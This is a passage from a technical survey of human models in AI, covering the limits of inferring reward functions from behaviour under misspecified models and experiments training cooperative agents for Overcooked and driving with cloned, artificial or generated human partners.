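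Observing a person in more environments does not help determine their reward function if the planner is unknown, because a planner that ignores the reward function can fit their behaviour in any number of environments. If the planner is known, demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can be enough, according to earlier proofs that *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on.

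### Why simplicity does not pick the right pair

Scientists usually choose the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by an object's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. They show that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest compatible pairs. In any compatible pair, applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into a degenerate pair. If the shortest compatible pair takes a million bits and those lines take 500, no degenerate pair needs more than 1,000,500 bits.

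A reasonable pair probably needs many more, because it has to record how strong each bias is in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but label it a conjecture. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Knowing every price people would pay does not determine how much of each price was due to bias.

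They don't need the conjecture for their other result. Define $-p$ as the planner that does with $R$ whatever $p$ would do with $-R$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \dot\pi$$

The description of $(-p, -R)$ is only two minus signs longer than that of $(p, R)$, so even if the reasonable pair were the simplest, a preference for simplicity would hardly favour it over a pair with the opposite goals.

Other measures of simplicity also fail to rule out degenerate pairs. Penalising only complicated reward functions favours the pair with zero reward, and penalising only complicated planners favours pairs whose planner takes the highest or lowest reward. Counting running time as well as length does not remove the degenerate pairs either. The results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the reasonable pair is a single symbol, but they would first have to know which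 pair is reasonable.

### Assumptions and evidence that break the tie

The robot needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward function or the planner that cannot be learned from observing behaviour. Noisy optimality is one such assumption. It rules out a planner that seeks the lowest reward, but it also rules out habit, so the robot infers that the commuter likes route A. A weaker assumption, that people prefer a shorter walk if all else is equal, would favour habit or ignorance as the explanation.

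People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. The theorem applies to them too, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. A designer could try to find these assumptions and build them in. People do not always agree, though. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and an experiment in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles.

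Evidence from inside the decision process can also help identify a person's goal. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls, although Bob is betting with great confidence. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want Bob to win and expect him to because he seems confident. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If Alice were a program, an engineer could check whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's confidence. This works only if the engineer knows what the program's variables stand for, which is much harder to establish for a brain.

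Pooling data from several people does not by itself identify their goals. If they share a planner $p$ but each has their own goal $R_i$, then $-p$ with the goals $-R_i$ fits the whole group equally well. A few recordings with known goals would rule out $-p$, because it would predict the wrong behaviour for them. The labelled tasks that Shah and colleagues used to train their planning network served this purpose.

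### Which wrong models still give the right optimal policy

Once a designer has chosen a human model, the question is how wrong it can be before the inferred goal becomes useless. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write $f$ for the model the robot assumes and $g$ for the process that really produces the behaviour. Both turn a reward function into a policy. With unlimited data, the robot settles on a reward function that explains the person's policy under $f$. The model $f$ is robust to $g$ if that reward function is always equivalent to the true one:

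$$f(R_1) = g(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; R_1 \equiv R_2 \quad \text{for all } R_1, R_2$$

The definition also requires that $f$ and $g$ differ, that $f$ gives an equivalent reward function when $f$ is correct, and that $g$ never produces a policy that is impossible under $f$. "Equivalent" can mean that the two reward functions have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

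The theorems cover three models. In the maximum causal entropy model, the person maximises reward plus a weighted bonus for varying their choices.

| Model the robot assumes | People for whom it still finds the right optimal policies | People for whom it still ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | Only those who fit the model exactly | None can be guaranteed |
| Noisy optimality | Anyone who sometimes takes every action and most often takes the best one | Noisily optimal people, whatever their β |
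| Maximum causal entropy | Some others, but the condition has no simple description | People who fit the model, whatever their weight |

The assumption that people act perfectly optimally fails as soon as someone makes a mistake. If a person takes the better of two routes 99% of the time and the worse one 1% of the time, the robot has to treat both as optimal, because it assumes nobody ever takes a worse route.

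A robot that assumes noisy optimality can identify a person's best option even when their choices don't fit the exponential formula, as long as they choose that option most often, but it may rank the other options wrongly. Suppose three dishes are worth 3, 2 and 0 to a person, who picks them 50%, 10% and 40% of the time. With β at 1, the robot takes the logarithm of each frequency and infers values of −0.69, −2.30 and −0.92. It correctly ranks the first dish highest but puts the worst dish above the second best, so it will serve the worst dish when the best runs out.

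The condition must hold in every state, and systematic errors break it, so assuming noisy optimality is robust mainly to the kind of error it already assumes. For example, the commuter most often takes the slower route, and the short-sighted person most often chooses the near option even when the far one is better.

Maximum causal entropy lies between the other two. A person whose behaviour fits this model can take a worse action more than half the time, because the bonus favours actions that leave many options open. In the earlier choice between one 10-minute route on the left and eight 12-minute routes on the right, the whole-route model with β = 1 gave the faster left turn a probability of only 48%. A robot that assumes turn-by-turn noisy optimality would infer from 52% of drivers turning right that the right turn was worth 0.08 points more.

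Skalse and Abate's result for β holds when the person really is noisily optimal, data is unlimited and any reward function is allowed. Doubling β then halves the inferred rewards, which leaves every ranking intact. With a short list of candidate goals, little data or a biased person, the robot can't make up for a wrong β by rescaling the rewards. The result can therefore be consistent with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that setting β too high does serious harm.

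### How large the errors can get

None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong beliefs about the outcomes of actions. Skalse and Abate showed that nearly correct values do not guarantee nearly correct rewards, contrary to what they had expected in their previous paper, from 2023.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the error as a distance between two reward functions. It removes the parts of each function that cannot affect the ranking of policies, scales what remains to length 1, and halves the distance between the results. The final value is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. It gives an upper bound on the return a robot can lose by optimising the wrong reward function, as a share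 of the range between the best and worst policies.

Their theorem on discounting covers any model whose predictions stay the same under potential shaping, which changes a reward function to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for some function $\Phi$ of the state. Shaping moves reward earlier or later without changing which policy is better. Optimality, noisy optimality and maximum causal entropy all have this property. If the robot's discount factor differs at all from the person's, and actions make some difference to what happens next, then no guarantee of a distance below 0.5 is possible.

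A cook who can go straight to the counter or stop at the stove on the way shows why. Going straight is worth 0, and the other rewards are invented:

| | Reward for reaching the stove | Reward for leaving it | Value of the detour at γ = 0.90 | Value at γ = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Goal 2 | 901 | −1,000 | 1 | −9 |

A cook with a discount factor of 0.90 behaves identically under both goals. A robot that assumes 0.91 sees the cook favour the detour and infers that the detour is worth 1. It infers this even if the cook has goal 2, under which the detour is worth −9 at the robot's discount factor.

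Goal 2 is strange in that a later penalty almost cancels its huge bonus. To reverse the choice, the penalty must exceed 100 when the discount factors differ by 0.01, and 1,000 when they differ by 0.001. A designer who can rule out such extreme rewards therefore limits the damage from a wrong model. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, provided the set still includes the true one.

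Wrong dynamics have a similar effect. In an example adapted from theirs, the person walks on a slippery floor, where a step to the right is equally likely to land them straight to the right, on the upper-right diagonal or on the lower-right diagonal. One reward function gives 1 point for all three landings. Another gives −1 for landing straight to the right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 point per step, so they lead to the same behaviour. On a dry floor the step always lands straight to the right, which earns 1 point under the first reward function and −1 under the second. A robot that thinks the floor is dry can't tell from the person's behaviour which reward function is true. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates that a small error in either the discount factor or the dynamics does not guarantee a small error in the reward.

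Skalse and Abate also prove that for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can reverse the inferred ranking. If one option is worth 0.01 more than another, a noisily optimal person with β = 1 picks it 50.25% of the time. Lowering that figure by half a percentage point makes the other option look better. By their measure, this is the largest possible error, but the person loses only 0.01 in reward if it is acted on. Requiring reward functions to have some minimum size does not remove the problem, because a reward function can meet the minimum through parts that have no effect on behaviour.

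### When a small model error gives a small reward error

Hong and colleagues also began with a negative theorem but reached a more optimistic conclusion. They measured the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra cross-entropy from predicting with the model instead of the person's true probabilities. They measured the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$ and the true ones $\theta^*$.

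The negative theorem covers tasks with continuous actions. For any assumed model, any set of recordings and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by less than $\varepsilon$ in every state and for every goal, but for whom

$$\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2 > \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{\theta,\theta'} \lVert\theta - \theta'\rVert^2$$

In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, preferring low numbers if θ is near 0 and high numbers if θ is near 1. But if θ is below 0.001, numbers within a tiny band around 1 become a billion times more likely than they would otherwise be. The robot's model leaves out this exception and is still almost exactly right, because if the band is a trillionth wide, the person lands in it only about 0.03% of the time even when θ is below 0.001. When the robot sees a single choice, 1, it infers that θ is near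 1. That choice is actually strong evidence that θ is near 0, so the inference is as wrong as it can be.

The theorem requires a quirk at exactly the recorded actions. It also requires recordings that this person would hardly ever produce, since more than 99.9% of their choices fall outside the band. Hong and colleagues reasonably treat the theorem as a warning about what is possible rather than a forecast.

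Their positive theorem assumes strong log-concavity. This means that the log probability of each action, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least $c$. Then, on average over sets of recordings,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s,\theta^*)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s,\theta^*))\big]$$

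where $\pi^*$ is the person's policy, $\tilde\pi$ is the robot's model of it, and the average on the right covers the states the person visits. Halving the model error halves the limit on the squared reward error.

With unlimited data, the reason is short. Let $L(\theta)$ be the model's cross-entropy when the robot assumes the parameters $\theta$. No parameters can predict better than the person's true probabilities, so $L(\theta^*)$ exceeds the minimum, $L(\tilde\theta)$, by at most the KL divergence. The curvature means that moving away from the minimum raises $L$ by at least $c/2$ times the squared distance. Together,

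$$\frac{c}{2}\,\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2 \le L(\theta^*) - L(\tilde\theta) \le \mathrm{KL}$$

Hong and colleagues assume log-concavity for both the person and the model. This argument requires it only for the model, where a designer can check it.

The limit is useful only if $c$ is not too small. Suppose a noisily optimal model with β = 1 describes a choice between two options whose values differ by θ. Then $c$ is the smallest value of $p(1-p)$ over the range of θ, where $p$ is the probability of choosing the better option. If θ can be as large as 3, $c$ is 0.045, and a KL divergence of 0.001 limits the typical error in θ to about 0.2. If θ can be as large as 6, the same divergence limits the error only to about 0.9. As choices approach certainty, $c$ approaches zero and the limit grows without bound, which fits the finding that perfect optimality tolerates no misspecification.

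Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary tasks. In a small grid world that Hong and colleagues describe, going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Someone who goes up could have a θ near either end, and a small error in the model could move the robot's estimate from one end to the other. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues leave the log-concavity condition mostly unexamined. They also object to the assumption that a single reward function fits best, which is false in most real tasks.

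Hong and colleagues derive further limits for people with the wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about the dynamics. For discounting, with $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions and rewards of at most $R_{\max}$,

$$\mathrm{KL} \le \frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,\lvert\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*\rvert$$

With five actions, rewards up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the right-hand side is 500. A model that guesses uniformly among five actions has a KL divergence of at most 1.61. The formula proves that the error vanishes as the discount factors converge, but its value is too large to be useful when they differ by a realistic amount.

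The experiments are more encouraging. In grid worlds and a game of landing a spacecraft, the reward error shrank steadily as the model improved. One test used recordings of ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a clone on the pooled recordings, treated it as the true person, and improved the robot's model by mixing in more and more of the clone. Most designers will not have such an easy way to make a model more accurate, and the robot had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad.

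### People who are still learning

These theorems assume that the person's policy stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* examines what a robot can infer while the policy is changing. It makes the weaker assumption that the person has no regret in the long run, meaning that the total reward they lose by not always taking the best option grows more slowly than the number of steps $T$.

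The robot can then learn what the person likes best. If it always copies their previous choice, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, its total loss is at most

$$1 + f(T)$$

where $f(T)$ limits the person's own loss. If $f(T)$ is $\sqrt{T}$, the robot loses at most 101 points over 10,000 steps, or about 0.01 per step.

The robot can't reliably learn anything more. Suppose a person always picks the first of two options. The options may be worth 0.5 each, or the first may be worth 1 and the second nothing. Always picking the first gives no regret in either case, so no method can tell the cases apart. Whatever the robot guesses, its reward estimates will be off by at least 0.35 in one of the cases, however long it watches. This matters if the preferred option later becomes unavailable.

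People reveal more about the rewards if they keep making mistakes. Under the paper's stronger assumption, they choose by the exponential formula from improving estimates of the rewards. A robot that knows β can then infer the rewards from how often they choose each option. Its average error shrinks towards zero as long as every option keeps a reasonable share of the choices. The upper limit on that error is inversely proportional to the rarest option's share, for the same reason that near-certain choices weaken Hong and colleagues' limit.

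### Errors that more demonstrations do not remove

Villin and colleagues let the robot choose the environments in which a person demonstrates a task. The robot tries each available environment in turn, then asks for demonstrations where it expects to learn most about the reward. The error is the return lost when a robot acts on the inferred reward function in the worst of those environments. If the person is noisily optimal with a known β, and the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the error after $n$ rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$.

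If the person departs from the model, for instance because the robot has β wrong, the guarantee gains a term proportional to the person's suboptimality:

$$\text{error} \lesssim \frac{A}{n} + B \times \text{suboptimality}$$

where $A$ and $B$ do not depend on $n$. The added term reflects how the person behaves rather than how much data the robot has, so further demonstrations don't reduce it. With invented figures, if $A$ is 10 and the added term is 0.5, the limit falls from 1.5 after ten rounds to 0.51 after a thousand, and never goes below 0.5. Only a better human model can lower it further.

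### Why the theorems seem to disagree

The optimistic and pessimistic theorems apply to different sets of reward functions. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function in their main results, including pairs that differ only by potential shaping. Moving from one to the other does not change the predicted behaviour, so the curvature $c$ is zero in that direction and Hong and colleagues' theorem gives no limit. A reward function with a few well-chosen parameters may have no such directions, but the designer then depends on those parameters being able to express what the person wants.

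The measures of error also differ. If a person values two options at 0.01 and 0, and a robot infers 0 and 0.01, each parameter is off by only 0.01 and the robot loses only 0.01 in return, but it ranks the options in the wrong order. Lost return is probably the best measure for a robot that will act in the environment where it learned. The ranking matters more if the robot will use the reward function elsewhere, where the same small error may lead to much larger losses.

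Even the optimistic theorems cannot establish that a human model is accurate enough. The KL divergence in Hong and colleagues' theorem measures how far the person's behaviour differs from what the model predicts for the person's true goal, and a designer cannot tell from ordinary recordings what that goal was. All four explanations of the commuter predict route A perfectly, so they would score the same on a test of predictions. To estimate the divergence, a designer needs recordings of people whose goals are known.

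## Training an AI partner against a human model

When the designer sets the task, the robot does not have to infer the goal. In Overcooked, for example, both cooks score by serving soup, so the robot needs a human model only to choose its own actions. The usual method is to look for the best response to the model by planning or reinforcement learning.

### Putting the human model inside the environment

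A cooperative task has two players, but a fixed human model turns it into a task for one. Let $T(s' \mid s, a_R, a_H)$ be the probability that the kitchen moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the robot takes action $a_R$ and the person takes action $a_H$. If the human model $\pi_H$ supplies the person's action, the robot faces an environment with transition probabilities

$$P(s' \mid s, a_R) = \sum_{a_H} \pi_H(a_H \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_R, a_H)$$

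The reward is likewise an average over the person's actions. The person's behaviour is now part of how the kitchen works, like the 20 steps a pot takes to cook, so any program that can learn or plan for one player can look for the best response to it.

For example, a soup is ready and another pot needs an onion. The human model gives a 70% chance that the person goes for a dish and a 30% chance that they go for an onion. The rewards, invented for this example, are 20 points for the team if the cooks fetch different things and 8 if they fetch the same thing. The team's expected reward is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 8 = 16.4 points if the robot fetches an onion and 11.6 if it fetches a dish. Instead of calculating these values, a reinforcement-learning program plays many thousands of games with the model and makes the actions that led to high scores more likely.

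An agent that trains with a competent human model from the start may learn very little. Carroll and colleagues found that in most of their kitchens, the agent left the cooking to the model and never became good at the game. They therefore began with self-play, in which the agent trains with copies of itself, and gradually replaced the copies with the human model.

### How training exploits a wrong model

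Let $J(\pi)$ be the score that a robot policy $\pi$ would earn with real people, and $\hat J(\pi)$ the score it earns with the human model. The model's error for that policy is $e(\pi) = \hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)$. Training selects the policy $\hat\pi$ that scores highest with the model, which may not be the policy $\pi^*$ that would score highest with people. Since $\hat J(\hat\pi)$ is at least $\hat J(\pi^*)$,

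$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le e(\hat\pi) - e(\pi^*)$$

Errors in the human model do damage when they favour some policies over others, because training tends to pick the policies that benefit. An error that raises every policy's score equally is harmless because it doesn't change which policy scores highest.

If 100 policies would each earn 100 points with real people, and the human model misjudges each score by an independent, normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 10, the best-looking policy will appear to earn about 125 points. With 10,000 such policies to choose from, the best will appear to earn nearly 140, but it will still earn 100 with a person. A more thorough search therefore overestimates the robot's score with real people by more, unless the human model improves too.

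Two cooks recorded in a kitchen rarely walk straight at each other, so a model cloned from their behaviour has little data to predict how a person would react to a robot that does. If the clone happens to step aside, the robot will learn to push ahead. Carroll and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to exploit cloned models in this way. One remedy they suggested, which resembles DAgger, is to record people playing with the current robot, refit the human model to those games and train the robot again.

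### The Overcooked experiment

Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens, each with a different coordination problem. The last column of the table shows how well two of their clones played together.

| Kitchen | Main difficulty | Score of paired clones |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks easily collide | Mostly similar to an average person's |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for a different job | Mostly similar |
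| Coordination Ring | The cooks have to get past each other on a narrow loop | Mostly similar |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can serve a soup alone | Much lower |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over a counter beats carrying them round it | Much lower |

The researchers recruited pairs of players online and kept 12 to 17 games per kitchen, each about 1,200 steps long. They discarded unfinished games and those that scored below roughly what one person could achieve alone. This removed some of the weakest players, whom an AI partner might also have to work with.

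The researchers split the games for each kitchen into two halves. They fitted one clone to the first half and used it to train the robot. They fitted a second clone to the other half and used it as the human proxy for testing. Because they had so few recordings, they described the state to the clones with 64 hand-chosen numbers, such as the distance to the nearest onion. The clones still got stuck sometimes, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers made them take a random action after three steps in the same place.

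The human-aware agent, which had trained with the first clone, did much better with the proxy than agents trained by self-play. The first clone also did much better than the self-play agents when the researchers used it as the robot, though it usually did worse than the human-aware agent. Training a small population of agents with one another worked no better than self-play. The human-aware agent still did worse than an agent trained directly with the proxy, and the gap shows how much performance was lost because the two clones differ.

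Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each person with only one kind of agent. The human-aware agent clearly outscored both agents trained without human data in three kitchens, and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. In some kitchens it even scored higher with a person than two people playing together. Carroll and colleagues attributed its weaker results in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit to the poor clones for those kitchens, which had given it the wrong expectations of human partners.

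This lead is somewhat fragile. The researchers excluded 41 games in which people mostly watched the AI or got in its way, apparently to see what would make it fail. With those games included, the human-aware agent's lead over the self-play agent fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), though its lead over the population-trained agent remained significant. Some users will test a robot in this way, so the full data may better reflect how the agent would perform in use.

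The human-aware agent's advantage is consistent with how well each model predicted people. Self-play in effect models the partner as a copy of the agent. Carroll and colleagues measured the cross-entropy of this model on the games between people and AIs, and it was far worse than the clone's. The self-play agents assigned almost no probability to some of the actions people took.

### A planner that got stuck

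Carroll and colleagues also tried planning, which was fast enough for only two of the kitchens. A planner that assumed a perfect partner did very well with a copy of itself but badly with the proxy, partly because its plans relied on the proxy moving much faster than it did. The score with the proxy rose sharply when the researchers gave the planner the proxy itself as its human model. When they gave it the other clone instead, the pair often got stuck for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing.

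To keep the search manageable, the researchers had made both clones always take their most probable action. This can leave the planner and the proxy stuck. Suppose the planner expects the proxy to step out of a doorway, but the proxy stays where it is. If the planner's best move is to wait, the state does not change, so the planner makes the same plan again and the proxy again stays put. The loop continues because neither ever acts at random.

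A real person would eventually move, so the simulation exaggerates the problem. But a robot that keeps replanning with a wrong model, without updating it when predictions fail, can repeat a mistake for a long time. The clone and the proxy were also fitted to games from the same group of players, so they probably resembled each other more than either resembled a new person.

### People adapt to the AI

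Self-play agents did better with real people than expected from their results with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues think this was because people adapt and the proxy does not. In Cramped Room, for example, these agents carried soup along only one path, even when someone was standing in the way, and people learned to keep that path clear. In Coordination Ring, the agents would often go only one way round and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

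The human-aware agent kept to the shorter path when it was carrying a dish to a finished soup, but tended to fit in with the person's choice of route when it was carrying onions. It could not learn that people adapt, because the clone it trained with never did. It may therefore work around a person who would soon have adapted to it.

People can also adapt to an AI partner without visibly changing the team's score. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) introduces software for running such games in a web browser and tests it on Overcooked. People who played with an AI tended to deliver the finished dishes and leave the onions to the AI, but the team's score showed no visible change. Pairs of people improved from game to game as they worked out a shared strategy.

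Any model fitted to recordings of two people can fail to predict how a person will adapt to a robot. If the recorded cooks spend half their time on onions, the model will predict that the robot's partner does the same. That prediction becomes wrong once the robot's behaviour leads the partner to leave the onions to it. Carroll and colleagues suggest giving the imitation model a memory, so that it can represent people who learn during a game. This would require recordings of people getting used to a robot.

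### Predicting how people react to the robot

In the driving study by Swamy and colleagues, the robot car that modelled the human driver as maximising a reward merged in front of the driver, while the car that used a directly fitted neural network waited. At that point, both models had been trained only on data from a driver alone on the road, and they made very similar predictions.

The robots' plans differed because the models disagreed about how the driver would react if the robot changed its plan. A robot improves its plan $u_R$ by making small changes to it, and the effect of a change on its reward $R_R$ is

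$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H} \cdot \frac{\partial u_H}{\partial u_R}$$

where $u_H$ is the driver's predicted plan. The last factor measures how much the driver would change course in response to the robot. In the network it was close to zero, because nothing in its data had reacted to anything. The reward-based model works out the driver's best plan afresh whenever the robot's plan changes, and that plan includes keeping away from other cars. Two human models can therefore fit the same recordings equally well and disagree about whether a person will make room.

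The reward-based model's initial advantage was partly luck, because its early training happened to leave some weight on avoiding other cars. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that with a different starting point and no reactions in the data, it could have failed just as the network did. The model also assumed that drivers know the robot's whole plan in advance.

They also trained a robot by reinforcement learning with no human model. It needed several orders of magnitude more data than the other robots and still did worse, though it also had to learn how cars move, while the others started with a model of this.

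The researchers then broke the reward-based model's assumptions in eight ways:

| Simulated driver | Change from the original driver |
|---|---|
| Obstructed view | Cannot see cars in its blind spots |
| Lane prediction | Swerves away if the robot turns slightly towards its lane |
| Short-sighted | Plans one step ahead instead of five |
| Uneven distance | Minds cars alongside less than cars in its own lane |
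| Bounded controls | Has half the usual limits on acceleration and turning |
| Blind-spot protective | Dislikes having a car in its blind spots |
| Panicking | Has the same reduced limits, and stops if a car is close behind |
| Aggressive | Tries to get in front of the robot |

The robot with the reward-based model did better at first with the altered drivers. With enough data, the robot with the network did equally well in most cases, but never better, even where the network's predictions had become more accurate.

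The aggressive driver shows how this can happen. The reward-based model wrongly predicted that this driver would slow down, so the robot merged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that merging loses the robot 1 point over the next five steps, because the driver is slow to give way, and gains it 6 points after that. The robot plans only five steps ahead, so with correct predictions it would stay behind. With the wrong model, it predicts a gain of 2 points in those five steps, merges, and gains 5 points overall.

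This is a poor argument for using a wrong human model, because the model's error only made up for the planner's short lookahead. A planner that looked further ahead would not have needed it. The reward function also favoured merging forcefully in front of a driver who was trying to get past, which a designer might not want. Still, designers should test the human model and the planner together, since a more accurate model can lower the robot's score.

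The choice of task matters too. In an earlier version of the study, the robot approached from behind and tried to get the driver to change lanes. Even when the robot's prediction was wrong, it almost always included the driver moving out of the way, so the robot made the right plan whichever model it used. Swamy and colleagues switched to the merging task because success there depended on predicting the driver's reaction.

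In the tests without retraining, both models coped with the lane-prediction and blind-spot-protective drivers, who behaved much like the original driver. The reward-based model did better with the slower drivers, and also with the aggressive driver and the one with an obstructed view.

### Training with varied artificial partners

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. A clone behaves more randomly than a trained agent, so training with it may have helped only by preparing the robot for a wider range of situations, and not because the clone resembled people. They thought this unlikely, because the population-trained agent should have had the same benefit. But they accepted that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

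Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, pursued this possibility with a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random starting point, and saved three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. They froze all 96 versions and trained a new agent to play well with partners drawn from this pool. The random starting points produce different conventions, such as which way to pass in a corridor, and the saved versions represent different levels of skill.

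The AI performed much better when its training pool included the less skilled versions as well as fully trained partners. With a human proxy, it averaged 10.6 deliveries per game, compared with 4.7 when the pool contained only fully trained partners. With partners that acted at random, it averaged 8.6, compared with 1.0.

Although Fictitious Co-Play trains without human data, its pool amounts to a human model. If $\pi_k$ is the policy of partner $k$ and $h$ is the game so far, the pool predicts the next action as

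$$P(a \mid s, h) = \sum_k P(k \mid h)\, \pi_k(a \mid s)$$

where $P(k \mid h)$ is the probability, given the game so far, that the partner is number $k$. Suppose half the pool usually goes left round a counter and half usually goes right, each 90% of the time. The first forecast for "left" is 50%. After one trip to the left it is 82%, and after three it is 90%. A noisily optimal model that values the routes equally would stay at 50%. The new agent doesn't calculate these probabilities, but its network has a memory, so it can learn to respond to a partner's habits in a similar way. (Laidlaw and Dragan's Boltzmann policy distribution can supply training partners too.)

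Strouse and colleagues tested their agents with 114 people, each of whom played with every kind of agent. Fictitious Co-Play agents scored significantly higher than an agent trained with a model that imitated human play, and people preferred them as partners.

The cloned human was a weak baseline, however, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and used half of that data for the clone and half for the proxy. Carroll and colleagues had about three times as many games. The result shows that a large pool of artificial partners can beat a clone fitted to very little data, but it does not show that human data is unnecessary.

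### Partners who want something else

Every partner in a Fictitious Co-Play pool trains to maximise the game's score, so the pool can leave out people with other preferences. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, using a kitchen where players can make onion or tomato soup, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup scores better. All the partners in the pool learned to make onion soup. When someone started a tomato soup, the agent trained with this pool put onions in it and made it worthless.

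Yu and colleagues give each training partner a hidden reward function, which is a randomly weighted sum of events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup. Each partner learns to maximise its hidden reward while playing with an agent that learns to maximise the game's score. The researchers keep the partners whose behaviour differs most, add an equal number trained to maximise the game's score, and train the final agent with this pool.

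Some hidden reward function can provably account for any fixed policy, but even a reward of zero everywhere does that. In practice, the method's success depends on whether the designer's list of events covers what people care about. The proof also does not cover people who adapt to the AI.

With an extreme partner, scripted only to put tomatoes in pots, the agent trained this way averaged 278 points, while three agents trained with ordinary pools averaged between 16 and 23. But with cloned players in three onion-only kitchens, the best agents did about equally well, probably in part because the clones reproduced only a narrow range of human play.

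In a study with 60 people, split into five groups with one kitchen each, players first tried the agents freely and then aimed for a high score. They preferred the hidden-reward agent during free play. When they aimed for points, it made 0.21 wrong additions to tomato soups per game, compared with about 0.4 for the others, and was the only agent that correctly added tomatoes. In another kitchen with several recipes, it averaged 383 points, compared with 317 to 324 for the others. With people who made onion soup in the first kitchen, it did about as well as the other agents, so its flexibility reduced performance little when people played for the best score.

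### A direct comparison of human and artificial data

*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares training on human and artificial data more directly. Its method, GAMMA, uses a generative model to create unlimited partners from a limited set of recorded games. One network compresses a game into 16 numbers, $z$, which describe the player's style. Another predicts the player's next action from $z$ and the game so far. Drawing a new $z$ produces a new partner, which may combine the styles of several recorded players.

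The recordings can come from people, artificial agents, or both. To combine the two, Liang and colleagues first train the generative model on artificial partners and then adjust it using a small number of human games. They also average the styles in those human games and draw new partners from around that average. The final agent therefore trains mostly with humanlike partners, even though artificial agents supplied most of the data.

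Eighty people played with nine kinds of agent in Counter Circuit and in a harder kitchen that added tomatoes. The table gives average scores. The agents listed differ only in the partners they trained with, and the three pools come from different methods of creating varied artificial partners.

| Training partners | Counter Circuit | Kitchen with tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play pool | 26 | 34 |
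| The same pool, through GAMMA | 58 | 65 |
| Pool of agents with incompatible conventions | 57 | 27 |
| The same pool, through GAMMA | 72 | 35 |
| Pool rewarded for varied behaviour | 76 | 64 |
| The same pool, through GAMMA | 81 | 88 |
| Cloned human | 54 | 85 |
| Human games, through GAMMA | 60 | 78 |
| Varied pool and human games, through GAMMA | 91 | 93 |

In the kitchen with tomatoes, training with a plain cloned human beat training directly with any of the three pools. In Counter Circuit, where Carroll and colleagues' clones had also been poor, two of the pools beat the clone. These results contradict the general claim that artificial partners are better, but they don't show that cloned humans are generally better. Liang and colleagues also used only eight agents for their Fictitious Co-Play pool instead of 32, which may have put the artificial partners at an unfair disadvantage this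 time.

Combining recorded games with artificial partners gave the highest average in each kitchen. The combination's lead over the plain clone was large in Counter Circuit but not statistically significant in the kitchen with tomatoes (p = 0.43). A designer who has a few dozen recorded games therefore has good reason to use them alongside artificial partners.

GAMMA cannot supply strategies that are missing from its data. The pool with incompatible conventions never learned to use tomatoes, so the partners generated from it didn't either. As a result, both agents did badly in that kitchen.

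About half of the participants were new to Overcooked, and their scores rose as they played more rounds. Participants played with the agents in random order, so this improvement didn't favour any one agent. The results don't show which agent would be best for someone who has worked with it for a week.

### Blocked states and unfamiliar kitchens

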